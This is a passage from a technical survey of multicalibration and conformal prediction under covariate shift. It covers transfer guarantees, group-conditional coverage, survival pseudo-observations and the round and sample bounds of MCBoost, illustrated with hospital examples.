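For each audit function h, Wu and colleagues square E[h(X) · (Y − v) | p(X) = v] and average over the predicted values. The result of Globus-Harris and colleagues requires this average to be at most γ³/(16m) on the target. Absolute violations transfer exactly from source to target, but squared ones don't, so the proof converts to absolute violations and back. This costs a square root, and the tolerance on the source has to be

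(γ³/(16m))² = γ⁶/(256m²)

For γ = 0.1 and m = 10, γ³/(16m) is 0.00000625, and its square is about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹. The sampling error in an average of yes-or-no outcomes can be as large as 0.5/√n, which falls to 0.00000625 only when n is about 6.4 billion.

This guarantees a mean squared error within 0.3 of the best possible. But for outcomes between 0 and 1, predicting 0.5 for everybody never has a mean squared error above 0.25, and it requires no training. Guaranteeing an error within 0.03 of the best possible would require γ = 0.01 and a tolerance a million times smaller than the current one.

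The published theorem also omits a correction for the size of the density ratio. Its proof uses only audit functions between −1 and 1, but multiplying such a function by a density ratio that reaches M can produce values up to M. Scaling the product back down divides the permitted tolerance by M². For ratios up to 10, the tolerance falls from 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ to 3.9 × 10⁻¹³. So the theorem shows that accuracy carries over in the limit of perfect multicalibration, but it can't be used to certify a predictor trained on a realistic amount of data.

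### Auditing against rival predictors

Deng and colleagues bound the squared error more directly. Under covariate shift,

target average of (p(X) − E[Y | X])² = E[w(X) · (p(X) − E[Y | X]) · (p(X) − Y)]

The right-hand side is an ordinary audit condition, except that w and E[Y | X] are unknown. The analyst therefore audits with every function of the form u(x) · (p(x) − q(x)), where u is a candidate ratio and q is a candidate outcome model, and doesn't have to know which candidates are accurate. If the true ratio and the true conditional mean are both among the candidates, p's excess squared error on the target is at most a. If they are only close to candidates, the bound grows by a term for each approximation.

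The same condition has a useful consequence even when every candidate model is poor. For any q,

(q − Y)² = (p − Y)² − 2(p − q)(p − Y) + (p − q)²

Averaged over a target whose ratio is in the class, the middle term is at most 2a in size and the last term is never negative, so p's mean squared error exceeds q's by at most 2a. A single predictor therefore does about as well as the best candidate on each covered target, even if the best candidate varies by target. With a = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.02, and the bound has no sixth power. But the analyst must pair every ratio with every rival model, and the audit functions change whenever p does.

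### Other error functions

The transfer arguments still work when the error Y − p(X) is replaced by a general function s(p(X), Y), as in HappyMap, the framework of Deng and colleagues. If the source average of u(X) · c(X) · s(p(X), Y) is at most a for every ratio u in the class and every group function c, and the true ratio is in the class, then the target average of c(X) · s(p(X), Y) is also at most a. This still assumes covariate shift. If the true ratio is only approximately in the class and s is bounded, the misspecification error enters as before, multiplied by the bound on s.

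For example, s = p(X)² − Y² makes the squared predictions match the average of Y². If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a hospital that uses such a predictor and an ordinary predictor of the mean, both with tolerance a, can estimate the variance of Y in the target to within 3a. Estimating the average of Y² adds an error of at most a, and squaring the estimated mean adds at most 2a. Another choice of s tests whether outcomes fall below a predicted quantile, and leads to guarantees for prediction sets.

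Only some choices of s are suitable, because we must be able to find a predictor that passes the audit. Deng and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds one when s is the derivative of a loss with respect to the prediction, provided the loss is smooth enough and bounded below on average. For s = p − Y, the loss is half the squared error.

### Treatment effects within groups

Kern and colleagues use products to extend their result from the average treatment effect to effects within groups. They audit the outcome models for treated and untreated patients with products of group functions and the same density ratios as before. If both ratios for a target are in the class, then for every group function c,

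|target average of c(X) · (predicted effect − true effect)| ≤ 2a

As before, the recorded covariates must account for who received the treatment. Every kind of patient must also have some minimum probability of receiving it and of not receiving it. Kern and colleagues also assume bounded outcomes. With a = 0.005, the predicted effect for a group that makes up 10% of the target can be off by 0.01/0.1 = 10 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of many treatments.

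The result preserves average effects within groups, but not calibration of the predicted effects, which Kern and colleagues leave aside. Calibrating each outcome model separately wouldn't ensure that the predicted effects are calibrated, because patients with the same predicted effect can have different predictions from both models. For example, a predicted effect of 5 points may be the difference between 15% and 10% for one patient and between 60% and 55% for another. The audit of both models would have to include groups defined by the predicted effect.

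The method has also been applied to the DR-learner, which constructs an outcome for each patient to stand in for the unobservable individual treatment effect, then fits one model to these outcomes. Survival analysis uses a similar stand-in for patients whose outcomes are missing.

### Censored survival times

Survival studies rarely follow everyone until death. A patient who leaves after two years is censored, which means we know only that the patient survived at least that long. If Y is survival past four years, an auditor can't compute Y − p(X) for that patient.

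Ye and Li (2024), in *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, replace Y with a pseudo-observation. They start from the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies the fractions of patients at risk who survive each successive death time. If S is this estimate from all n patients and S₋ᵢ is the estimate without patient i, the pseudo-observation for that patient is

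n · S − (n − 1) · S₋ᵢ

Suppose one of four patients dies after one year, one leaves the study after two, one dies after three, and one is still alive after five. The estimated probability of surviving past four years is 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. Leaving the patients out one at a time gives estimates of 0.5, 1/3, 2/3 and 0, so their pseudo-observations are 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The average is 0.375, as it should be, although −0.5 and 1.5 can't be probabilities. The patient who left the study gets 0.5 because half of the patients still under observation at the next death survived it.

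An audit with pseudo-observations works if they are right on average for each kind of patient. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) requires the mean of such stand-ins given X to equal the true survival probability given X. Ye and Li assume that censoring is independent of survival time, covariates and population, or allow it to depend on a coarse summary of the covariates with finitely many values, such as an age band. *Calibration plots for multistate risk predictions models* (2023) notes that in the second case, pseudo-observations are valid if computed separately within each group the summary defines.

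Under these assumptions, Ye and Li obtain a multicalibrated predictor whose average in an unlabelled target is competitive with inverse propensity weighting. It can predict either the probability of surviving past a time t or the restricted mean survival time, the average time survived, counted only up to t. They assume that survival and censoring times have the same distribution given X in both populations. The transfer step needs this assumption only for survival times, because it uses no follow-up data from the target.

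If sicker patients leave the study early for reasons that X doesn't record, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is too high, and so are the pseudo-observations on average. The audit would then push the predictor toward the wrong survival probabilities, and a predictor could pass it perfectly while overestimating survival in both populations.

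## Coverage within groups as coverage under reweighting

The predictors so far return one number for each patient. A hospital planning its beds may also want a range that will probably contain a new patient's length of stay, such as 2 to 8 days. Such a range is a prediction set, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the true outcome. Analysts usually aim for coverage of 1 − α, where α, the permitted miscoverage, is often 10%. Coverage is an average over patients, so it changes with the mix of patients, and the algebra that protects average outcomes against such changes also applies to coverage.

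### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses any fitted model to build prediction sets with a chosen coverage. The analyst fits the model on one part of the data and keeps n other labelled records for calibration. A score S(x, y) measures how badly an outcome y fits the model at x. A common choice is the distance between y and the predicted value.

With 99 calibration records and α = 0.1, the analyst sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 3 days, a new patient with a predicted stay of 5 days gets the set from 2 to 8 days. If the new patient comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). These bounds hold even for a bad model,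 which only makes the sets wider.

This coverage is an average over the whole population. It could be 98% for one half of patients and 82% for the other. In a target population where the second group makes up 80% of patients, coverage would then be 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2%.

### The equivalence

Write 1{Y ∈ C(X)} for the indicator that the prediction set C(X) contains Y. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from the fact that the following two conditions are equivalent:

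P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) = 1 − α, for every x

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0, for every function f

To prove it, let k(x) be the coverage at x. Averaging over Y first turns the left-hand side of the second condition into E[f(X) · (k(X) − (1 − α))]. If k(x) = 1 − α everywhere, this is zero for every f. Conversely, if it is zero for every f, it is zero for f(x) = k(x) − (1 − α). The average square of k(X) − (1 − α) is then zero, so k(x) = 1 − α except perhaps on a set of probability zero.

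With continuous covariates and no assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee the first condition with sets of useful size. The second condition is easier to relax, because we can require it only for f in some class F. If f is non-negative with a positive average, dividing by E[f(X)] turns it into a statement about the tilted population:

coverage in the source tilted by f = 1 − α

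This condition is coverage within a group when f is the group's indicator, and coverage on a target when f is a density ratio. If F contains only the constant 1, it reduces to coverage over the whole source.

The relaxed condition is multiaccuracy again, with the event "the set contains Y" as the outcome and the constant 1 − α as its prediction, so approximating the ratio works as it did for averages. Deng and colleagues proved that if the condition holds over a class of candidate ratios with tolerance a, coverage on an unseen target is within a + β of 1 − α, where β is the root-mean-square distance between the true ratio and the class. They proposed the condition at about the same time as Gibbs and colleagues, but mainly analysed the case where the distribution is known exactly.

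### Exact coverage and "at least" coverage

Conformal methods usually guarantee coverage of *at least* 1 − α. This is what a user wants for a single population, but it is a weak guarantee when groups are combined. Suppose coverage is 90% overall and 98% in a group that makes up half the population. Both figures meet a 90% requirement, but coverage in the other half is only 82%.

If coverage is at least the target level in each group, it is also at least that level in any mixture of the groups, because inequalities can be added together and multiplied by positive numbers. The guarantee doesn't extend to other reweightings. Weighting only the other half, for example, uses the indicator 1 minus the indicator of the group, and subtracting one inequality from another doesn't preserve it.

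Equalities can also be subtracted. If coverage is exactly 90% overall and exactly 90% in the group, it is also exactly 90% in the other half. More generally, if coverage is exact in every group, it is exact under reweighting by any non-negative function in the span of the group indicators (the set of their weighted sums, including those with negative weights).

An upper bound on coverage in the group gives some protection to the rest of the population. If overall coverage is at least 90% and the group is half the population with coverage of at most 91%, the other half has coverage of at least 89%. The protection is weaker when the rest of the population is small. If the group is 90% of the population, the same bounds guarantee only 81% coverage among the rest.

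Even exact coverage within every group does not guarantee the same coverage on a target whose ratio lies outside the span of the group indicators. Suppose that, in the earlier population with two binary attributes A and B and four equally common combinations, a prediction set covers 98% of people with A = B and 82% of everyone else. Coverage is then exactly 90% in each of the four single-attribute groups, and on every target whose ratio is a weighted sum of their indicators. But on a target where A and B differ for 90% of people, coverage is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 98% = 83.6%.

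If groups don't overlap, the analyst can run split conformal prediction separately in each one. For overlapping groups, an older approach calibrates one threshold per group and gives each person the largest threshold among their groups. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group, but it gives no upper bound on coverage, and the prediction sets are often much too wide.

### Fitting the threshold with the new patient included

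Gibbs and colleagues obtain the stronger guarantee by letting the threshold depend on x. They fit it by quantile regression, which minimises the pinball loss. For a threshold t and a score S, this loss is

(1 − α) · (S − t) if S ≥ t, and α · (t − S) if S < t

With α = 0.1, the loss for a score one unit above the threshold is nine times the loss for a score one unit below it. Raising t slightly reduces the loss by 1 − α per unit for each score above t and increases it by α per unit for each score below t. These changes cancel when a share α of the scores lies above t, so the best constant threshold is a 1 − α quantile. Quantile regression replaces the constant t with a function g(x).

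The method works as follows.

1. Choose d functions of the covariates, such as group indicators, and let F be their span.
2. For a candidate outcome y of the new patient, compute its score. Then find the g in F with the smallest total pinball loss over the n calibration records and the new patient, using y as the new patient's outcome.
3. Keep y in the prediction set if its score is at most g at the new patient's covariates.

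If F contains only constants, this gives the same set as split conformal prediction.

The proof looks at what happens when we move g slightly in the direction of some f in F. At the minimum, no such move can lower the loss. This means that every record i has a number eᵢ such that, for every f in F,

Σ f(Xᵢ) · eᵢ = 0

where the sum runs over all n + 1 records. The number eᵢ is 1 − α if the score lies above the threshold and −α if it lies below. If the score lies exactly on the threshold, eᵢ is somewhere between these values.

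The coverage error of record i is α if the score is at most the threshold and −(1 − α) otherwise. This error is always at least −eᵢ, and equals it whenever the score differs from the threshold. So for a non-negative f, the coverage errors weighted by f(Xᵢ) sum to zero or more.

When y is the true outcome, the new patient enters the fit in the same way as the calibration patients, so the new patient's weighted coverage error has the same expected value as any calibration patient's, and that value is zero or more. This gives the lower bound in their Theorem 2, that coverage in the source tilted by f is at least 1 − α for every non-negative f in F with a positive average. The bound requires no assumption about the distribution of Y given X.

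The inequality holds for the whole span, so it is stronger than a guarantee of at least 90% coverage in each group. If F contains the constant 1 and the indicator of the group that holds half the population, it also contains the indicator of the other half, so the method covers that half with probability at least 90% too.

The theorem also limits overcoverage. If the scores have a continuous distribution given X, a fit with d free weights passes through at most d scores, just as a line can pass through two points. Each of those scores adds at most |f(Xᵢ)| to the sum, so for every f in F,

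|E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))]| ≤ d/(n + 1) · E[max |f(Xᵢ)|]

If the target's density ratio lies in F and never exceeds M, coverage thus exceeds 1 − α by at most dM/(n + 1).

When F is the span of the indicators of |G| groups, dividing by a group's share P(G) gives the corollary for groups:

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + |G|/((n + 1) · P(G))

| Number of groups | Calibration records | Share of the group | Upper slack |
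|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 25% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.20 |

In the first row, coverage lies between 90% and 91%. In the second, the upper bound is 110%, which says nothing.

Randomisation makes coverage exactly 1 − α for every tilt in F, whether or not the scores are continuous. The analyst draws a number U uniformly between −α and 1 − α and keeps y if the new patient's e is less than U. Given e, this happens with probability 1 − α − e, so the expected coverage error is −e, and its average weighted by f is exactly zero. The drawback is that the set depends partly on a random draw.

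Because e never decreases as the candidate's score rises, a binary search can find the largest score to keep without fitting a separate regression for every possible y, which would be impractical. The set contains every outcome with a score up to that value.

### Rich classes of reweightings

The span of d functions may be too small for an analyst who has no list of likely shifts. But the analyst can't keep adding functions indefinitely, because once d reaches n + 1, the fit can pass through every score, and the prediction set contains every possible outcome.

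Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty. They write the threshold as a weighted sum of d chosen functions plus a smooth function h from a kernel class, an infinite family whose members are built from bumps K(x₀, x) centred at different points x₀. The penalty is λ times the squared norm of h, which measures how complicated h is.

As with the shrunken hospital predictor, a penalty breaks the first-order condition by a known amount. Suppose the target is the source tilted by a single bump, f(x) = K(x₀, x), which stands for patients similar to x₀. Apart from a small term for scores on the threshold, coverage there is

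1 − α − 2λ · (average of h(x₀) over calibration samples) / E[f(X)]

Coverage is too low where h is positive, because the penalty makes the threshold lower than it would be if fitted to the data alone. Where h is negative, coverage is too high. For example, with λ = 0.005, h(x₀) = 1.2 and an average bump height of 0.3, the shortfall is 0.012/0.3 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so nominal 90% coverage becomes 86%.

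The average of h(x₀) over samples is unknown, but the analyst can replace it with the value fitted on the calibration data. Under regularity conditions, the resulting error is of order √(d · log n / n), uniformly over reweightings whose size is limited and whose average isn't too close to zero. The analyst can therefore estimate coverage for a given reweighting, but that coverage may well be below 1 − α. Reweightings that use only the d unpenalised functions still have coverage of at least 1 − α.

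A variant that penalises the steepest slope of the smooth part does give a bound. For a tilt f whose slope never exceeds L, coverage is at least 1 − α − λL/E[f(X)]. Gibbs and colleagues still prefer kernels for real data, because with many covariates the slope version can have far higher coverage than required.

### The calibration sample that was drawn

Quantile regression on group indicators goes back to *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022), which fits the regression without the new patient. Its algorithm, BatchGCP, starts from any threshold function and adds an adjustment for each group, so a person in two groups receives both adjustments. The algorithm picks the adjustments that minimise the pinball loss. With continuous scores, coverage at the minimum is exactly 1 − α in every group on the distribution used for fitting, because if it were wrong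 in some group, changing that group's adjustment alone would lower the loss further. Coverage is therefore also exactly 1 − α under every reweighting in the span of the group indicators.

With a finite calibration sample this is only approximate, and the two methods have different kinds of guarantee. Theorem 2 of Gibbs and colleagues guarantees coverage on average over all the calibration samples the hospital could have drawn. One sample might lead to 87% coverage and another to 93%, but the hospital has only one sample and wants to know the coverage it will get from that sample.

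Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that ordinary split conformal prediction with a large calibration sample falls below its target coverage of 1 − α for about half of all such samples. A standard bound limits the probability that coverage falls more than γ below 1 − α to at most exp(−2nγ²), where n is the number of calibration records. With 1,000 records and a probability of 5%, γ is 3.9 percentage points, so a hospital that aims for 93.9% coverage has at most a 5% chance that its sample gives less than 90%.

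Jung and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for groups. As Gibbs and colleagues quote it, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration sample, coverage in a group is off by at most a constant times

((log(1/δ) + d · log n) / (n · P(G)²))^(1/4)

For 5 groups, 2,000 records, a group share of 25% and δ = 0.05, this expression is 0.76 before the constant, which is too large to be a useful bound. The averaged bound for the same case was 0.01, but this doesn't make it the better guarantee, because it doesn't limit how much coverage varies between samples. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, however, their method also stayed closer to the target coverage than quantile regression without the new patient.

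BatchGCP has the practical advantage that the hospital fits one threshold function and can publish it. The other method needs the calibration data again for each new patient, although updating the fit is fast.

### Coverage at each threshold

Prediction sets can have exact coverage in every group and still be uninformative. Suppose a method returns, for each patient, the set of all possible outcomes with probability 90% and the empty set with probability 10%. Its coverage is exactly 90% at every x and under every reweighting, but its sets provide no information about any patient.

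The second algorithm of Jung and colleagues, BatchMVP, rules this out by also requiring the right coverage among people who receive the same threshold. They call the requirement quantile multicalibration. It stands to BatchGCP's guarantee as multicalibration stands to multiaccuracy. For every group G and threshold v, with tolerance a, it implies

|coverage among people in G with threshold v − (1 − α)| ≤ √(a / P(G and v))

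where P(G and v) is the share of the population in G with threshold v. With a = 0.0001, coverage can be off by 5 points for a combination that holds 4% of the population, and by 10 points for one that holds 1%.

BatchMVP rounds the thresholds to a grid and finds the combination of group and threshold with the largest squared coverage error, weighted by its share of the population. It shifts the threshold for those people to the grid value that brings coverage closest to 1 − α, and repeats until the requirement holds. Every shift lowers the pinball loss by at least a fixed amount, so the process must stop. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and their density never exceeds ρ, it needs at most 32ρ³/a² rounds.

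The published finite-sample guarantee is very loose. Even in the most favourable case, ρ = 1, the worst-case theorem requires about 9 × 10¹⁸ calibration records for 20 groups and a = 0.01. Jung and colleagues point out that the algorithm usually stops after far fewer rounds than in the worst case, and that a bound based on the actual number of rounds can then be used.

Deng and colleagues warn that coverage at each threshold may require much longer intervals than coverage within groups. Coverage within groups is enough for a hospital that only needs coverage to hold when its mix of patients changes, provided that the sets aren't randomised in the trivial way described above.

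### One known density ratio

If the hospital knows its target in advance, it can correct for that target alone. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration score by the density ratio w and use a weighted quantile as the threshold. The quantile also includes the new patient's weight, placed at an infinite score.

In the first hospital example, the ratio was 0.5 for younger patients and 3 for older ones. With 80 younger and 20 older calibration patients, the weights add up to 100. A new older patient adds a weight of 3, which brings the total to 103. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 92.7, or 90% of the total. Coverage on the target is at least 90%, averaged over calibration samples. We need to know the ratio only up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels.

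Large ratios make the sets wide or even useless. Suppose again that older patients make up 1% of the source and 60% of the target, so their ratio is 60. The weights of 500 calibration records add up to about 500, and a new older patient adds 60 more, which is placed at an infinite score. That is 60/560 = 10.7% of the total weight, which leaves only 89.3% on finite scores. The 90% quantile is therefore infinite, and the set contains every possible outcome.

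The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common rule of thumb for how much information remains. For 1,000 records in this example, it is about 28. In the milder example with ratios 0.5 and 3, it is half the number of records.

Weighting is valid for one target, while the method of Gibbs and colleagues can include both the constant 1 and w in the class F, which guarantees coverage on source and target with the same prediction sets. Adding the ratios for other targets to F extends the guarantee to those targets.

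Analysts rarely know w exactly. Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès for estimated weights, under which coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error in the weights. This matches the worst-case Δ/2 for inverse propensity weighting. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, learn calibration weights from unlabelled target records without estimating the ratio.

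Pournaderi's own result concerns the calibration sample actually drawn. In earlier bounds, a sample of n records with a largest ratio of B counted as only n/B records, which is too pessimistic when few patients have large ratios. Suppose α is 5% and a subgroup with a ratio of 21 makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, while everyone else has a ratio of 0.99. The weighted quantile varies mainly because of the patients whom the prediction set misses, and they are only 5% of the target. In the worst case they include the whole subgroup, and their average ratio is 5.2. The effective number of records is therefore closer to n/5.2 than to n/21.

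If coverage is too low by γ, the fitted threshold must lie below a fixed quantile of the target's scores. One weighted sum over the calibration records must then exceed its mean by at least γ, and a standard inequality bounds the probability of this. With 10,000 records, miscoverage exceeds 5% by at most 1.2 points for 95% of calibration samples, compared with 3.4 points under the bound that uses only the largest ratio. To certify the original 5%, the analyst runs the method at a slightly higher coverage level. This version still requires the density ratio and an upper limit on it.

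### Weights around each patient

Another family of methods gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new one, and needs no list of targets. Simply centring the weights on the new patient's covariates can make coverage too low or too high, even without any shift.

Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, fix this by centring the weights on a random point near the new patient. Suppose age is the only covariate, the new patient is 70, and the random point is 71. Given that draw, the new patient is like a random member of the source population tilted toward ages near 71. This is a covariate shift with a known ratio, so the weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues has coverage of at least 1 − α under this shift. Averaging over the random points gives coverage of at least 1 − α over the whole source population.

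Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, explain the repair with the general condition that the normalised weight at each covariate value must average to one over the randomness in the weights. The random centre satisfies this condition, but a centre fixed at the new patient generally doesn't.

Hore and Barber also bound coverage under reweighting. Suppose the random point lies at most h away from the new patient and the weights cover the same distance. If the density ratio changes by at most L per unit of distance, coverage on the target is at least

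1 − α − h · L

If h is one year and the ratio changes by at most 0.02 per year of age, actual coverage is at least 88% when the nominal level is 90%. This holds for every ratio that smooth, so the ratio doesn't have to be specified in advance.

For groups with sharp boundaries the bound is weaker, because it subtracts the share of the group that lies within 2h of the boundary. If the group is everyone aged 60 to 80, with ages spread evenly, and h is one year, that share is 4/20, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 70%. Reducing h to 0.1 years would cut the loss to 2 percentage points. But 2,000 calibration patients spread evenly across a 60-year age range would put only about 7 in each window, and a prediction set with α = 10% contains every possible outcome when the window has fewer than 9 patients. The problem gets worse with more covariates, because the number of patients in a window scales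 as h^d, where d is the number of covariates.

So the method suits a hospital that expects gradual shifts in a few covariates. If the hospital is instead concerned about a few known groups, group indicators give the full 1 − α coverage with far less data. Two analysts with the same data can also get different prediction sets for the same patient, which some users will find hard to accept.

### Choosing the class

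One objection to the method of Gibbs and colleagues is that the source hospital rarely knows which reweightings matter. F may miss the actual shift if it is too small, and the sets may become wide if it is large.

Some of the extra width is unavoidable. If stays vary more among older patients, their prediction sets have to be wider to reach the target coverage, and a single threshold covers these patients too rarely. But width can also come from fitting noise. In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found that the sets grew as they added more covariates unrelated to the outcome.

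Gibbs and colleagues reply that the choice should follow knowledge of the field, and that the analyst doesn't have to treat all covariates alike. The analyst can put functions for which coverage must hold into the unpenalised part and the rest into the kernel part, where they can read off the estimated coverage near any kind of patient. If the estimates show a serious shortfall somewhere, the analyst can add a function for it and refit. The theorems assume a class and a penalty fixed in advance, so they don't apply to such adjustments. Gibbs and colleagues expect small adjustments to do little harm, and choosing the penalty by cross-validation made little difference to coverage in their experiments.

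Deng and colleagues show that their own algorithm need not add much width when the initial thresholds are already close to the true conditional quantiles. If the mean squared distance between the two is b, then under conditions on the distribution of Y given X, correcting the thresholds for a whole class of functions leaves that distance at no more than a constant times b. A hospital with a good model of the spread of its outcomes can therefore protect against many shifts without much extra width, but the result doesn't guarantee this for a hospital that starts with a poor model.

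## Learning such a predictor from finite data

These guarantees all assume a predictor that passes the audit. Ordinary training often doesn't produce one, as with the shrunken hospital predictor, so the usual approach is to repair a predictor after training. The standard method, MCBoost (multicalibration boosting), adds a series of corrections to the predictor, each fitted to the errors that remain.

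### The algorithm

In Ye and Li's version, the analyst takes any trained predictor p and splits additional labelled source records into a calibration set and a validation set. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. Audit: compute the residuals Y − p(X) on the calibration set and fit a regression that predicts them from X. This gives one or more candidate functions, for instance one per group.
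2. Select: on the validation set, average the product of each candidate and the residuals. Keep the candidate with the largest average in absolute value.
3. Stop if that violation, divided by the candidate's root-mean-square size, is within the tolerance.
4. Otherwise add a multiple of the candidate to p, cut off any predictions below 0 or above 1, and return to step 1.

The regression makes the search feasible, since nobody can check an infinite audit class one function at a time. Adding the best multiple of a function h to the predictor lowers the mean squared residual by E[h(X) · (Y − p(X))]² / E[h(X)²]. The function that best fits the residuals is therefore the one with the largest violation relative to its size. To obtain multicalibration rather than multiaccuracy, the analyst fits the regression separately within ranges of the predicted value.

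The shrunken hospital predictor gives 12% to younger patients and 22% to older ones, when the true rates are 10% and 30%. Suppose the audit class contains the indicators of the two age groups, the tolerance on the raw violations is 0.01, and the step is fixed at one percentage point. In four rounds, the algorithm raises the older group's prediction to 25%, where the violation is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and lowers the younger group's to 11%. On the target with 60% older patients, the average prediction rises from 18% to 19.4%, still 2.6 points below the truth. A tighter tolerance would bring it closer but take more rounds.

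### How many rounds it can take

A short calculation limits the number of rounds. Suppose c takes values between −1 and 1 and E[c(X) · (Y − p(X))] exceeds a. (If it is below −a, use −c instead.) Replace p with p + a · c. Expanding the square gives

E[(Y − p − a · c)²] = E[(Y − p)²] − 2a · E[c · (Y − p)] + a² · E[c²]

The middle term subtracts more than 2a², and the last adds at most a², so each update lowers the mean squared error by more than a². Clipping predictions to the range from 0 to 1 never raises the error, because outcomes lie in that range. The error starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so the algorithm stops within 1/a² rounds.

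Suppose the source hospital wants an error of at most one percentage point on every target whose density ratio is in the class and never exceeds 20. Scaling the ratios to lie between 0 and 1 divides the tolerance by 20. This gives a = 0.01/20 = 0.0005, so 1/a² is four million rounds.

Actual runs should need far fewer than 1/a² rounds, partly because the squared error can't fall below that of the true conditional mean. The initial predictor's excess error over that minimum therefore limits the number of rounds. In the four-round example this excess was 0.0016, which allows at most 16 rounds, while 1/a² is 10,000.

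The fixed step a is also too small for density ratios. A ratio w with maximum 20 has E[w²] ≤ 20 · E[w] = 20, so the scaled function w/20 has a mean square of at most 0.05. With the best step size, each round lowers the squared error by at least 20a².

| Assumptions, with a = 0.0005 | Most rounds possible |
|---|---|
| Squared error falls from 1 to 0 | 4,000,000 |
| Initial predictor within 0.001 of the lowest possible squared error | 4,000 |
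| The same, with the best step size each round | 200 |

Even the last figure is for the case where every violation is barely above the tolerance. Early violations are usually larger, and one regression can correct many groups at once.

### Where the updates lead

Ye and Li work out what the algorithm would converge to with unlimited data and rounds. Every update adds a multiple of an audit function, so the predictor always equals the initial one plus a function in the span of the audit class. For squared error, the limit is a projection, the predictor of this form closest to the true conditional mean in mean square. For other losses, such as the pinball loss, a different measure of distance replaces mean square. At the limit, E[h(X) · (Y − p(X))] = 0 for every h in the span and for every function that members of the span can approximate arbitrarily well.

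This protected class can be much larger than the audit class. If the auditor uses a fixed list of groups, the protected class contains only weighted sums of their indicators. If the auditor instead uses every rule of the form "age above t", a weighted sum of k rules is a step function of age with up to k + 1 steps, and step functions can approximate any function of age with a finite mean square. An auditor that checks one age cut-off at a time can therefore protect against every covered shift in the age distribution whose ratio has a finite mean square.

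The result depends on how well the auditor searches. Ye and Li assume that in every round the auditor finds a function whose violation, relative to the function's size, is at least κ times the largest in the whole span. This assumption can fail. In the population where the true rate depends on whether A = B, the constant predictor's residuals average zero in every single-attribute group. A tree-fitting routine that adds a split only if that split immediately improves the fit therefore finds no violation and has κ = 0, even though two successive splits would reveal the error.

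κ can also be small in more ordinary cases. If a population consists of 100 equally large, non-overlapping groups with errors of the same size, an auditor that returns one group at a time has κ = 1/√100 = 0.1, whereas a regression on all 100 group indicators at once has κ = 1.

### Faster rates and the stopping rule

For smooth losses, Ye and Li prove that the excess over the limiting loss after B rounds is at most proportional to 1/B. For squared error, the excess shrinks geometrically. If D is the mean squared distance between the current predictor and the limit, the largest violation in the span, relative to size, is √D. The auditor finds a violation of at least κ√D, and the best step reduces D by the square of that violation. Each round therefore removes at least a fraction κ² of D, though Ye and Li's published constant is κ²/4. At the κ² rate with κ = 0.1, reducing D from 0.25 to 0.000001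 takes at most about 1,240 rounds, whereas assuming only a fixed gain per round gives a bound of 250,000.

The pinball loss used for prediction sets has a kink, but its expected value is smooth if outcomes have a bounded density given X. Without smoothness, Ye and Li guarantee only a rate of 1/√B, and only for the average of the successive predictors.

They also prove that the stopping rule is valid. If the algorithm stops because the violation relative to size is below a, and the sample is large enough, then for every h in the span

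|E[h(X) · (Y − p(X))]| ≤ (2a/κ) · √E[h(X)²]

For a density ratio with maximum 20, the square root is at most 4.5. With a = 0.001, the bound on the target error is 0.9 points if κ = 1 and 9 points if κ = 0.1. The stopping rule certifies multicalibration only for a known κ, though Ye and Li treat it as a certificate. The analyst can't compute κ without knowing the largest violation in the span.

### How much data it takes

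Labelled records are usually a tighter constraint than computing time, because each round is only a regression. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the source and the whole of the target, so its target-to-source ratio is 20. Among 50,000 source records, 2,500 belong to this group, and the average of their yes-or-no outcomes has a standard error of up to one percentage point. This limit applies to any algorithm, including inverse propensity weighting.

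The theory asks for more, because it must cover every function in the audit class and every round. Ye and Li's sample size is of order

(V + log(B/δ)) / a²

where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the audit class is, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With V = 20, B = 1,240, δ = 5% and a = 0.001, this is about 30 million records before an unspecified constant. Earlier analyses drew fresh validation records in every round, which would raise the figure to about 29 billion.

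The proof doesn't fully support the saving from reusing validation records. It bounds the sampling error for each round's predictor as though that predictor were fixed in advance, but with reuse, every predictor after the first depends on those records. Adding up the failure probabilities over the rounds doesn't account for this dependence. A cautious analyst would set aside separate records for a single final audit.

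Noise also affects which violation the auditor selects. If 100 groups of 25 patients each all have a true rate and a prediction of 50%, the largest gap between prediction and observed rate will typically be about 26 points by chance alone. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) therefore divide each group's calibration error by its standard deviation under perfect calibration before taking the maximum. They found that the measure became noisy without this step. The division in Ye and Li's stopping rule has a similar effect. For a group indicator, it gives the average residual times the square root of the group's share, which has about the same sampling error for small and large groups. But their selection step still compares the raw violations.

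### Calibration against overall error

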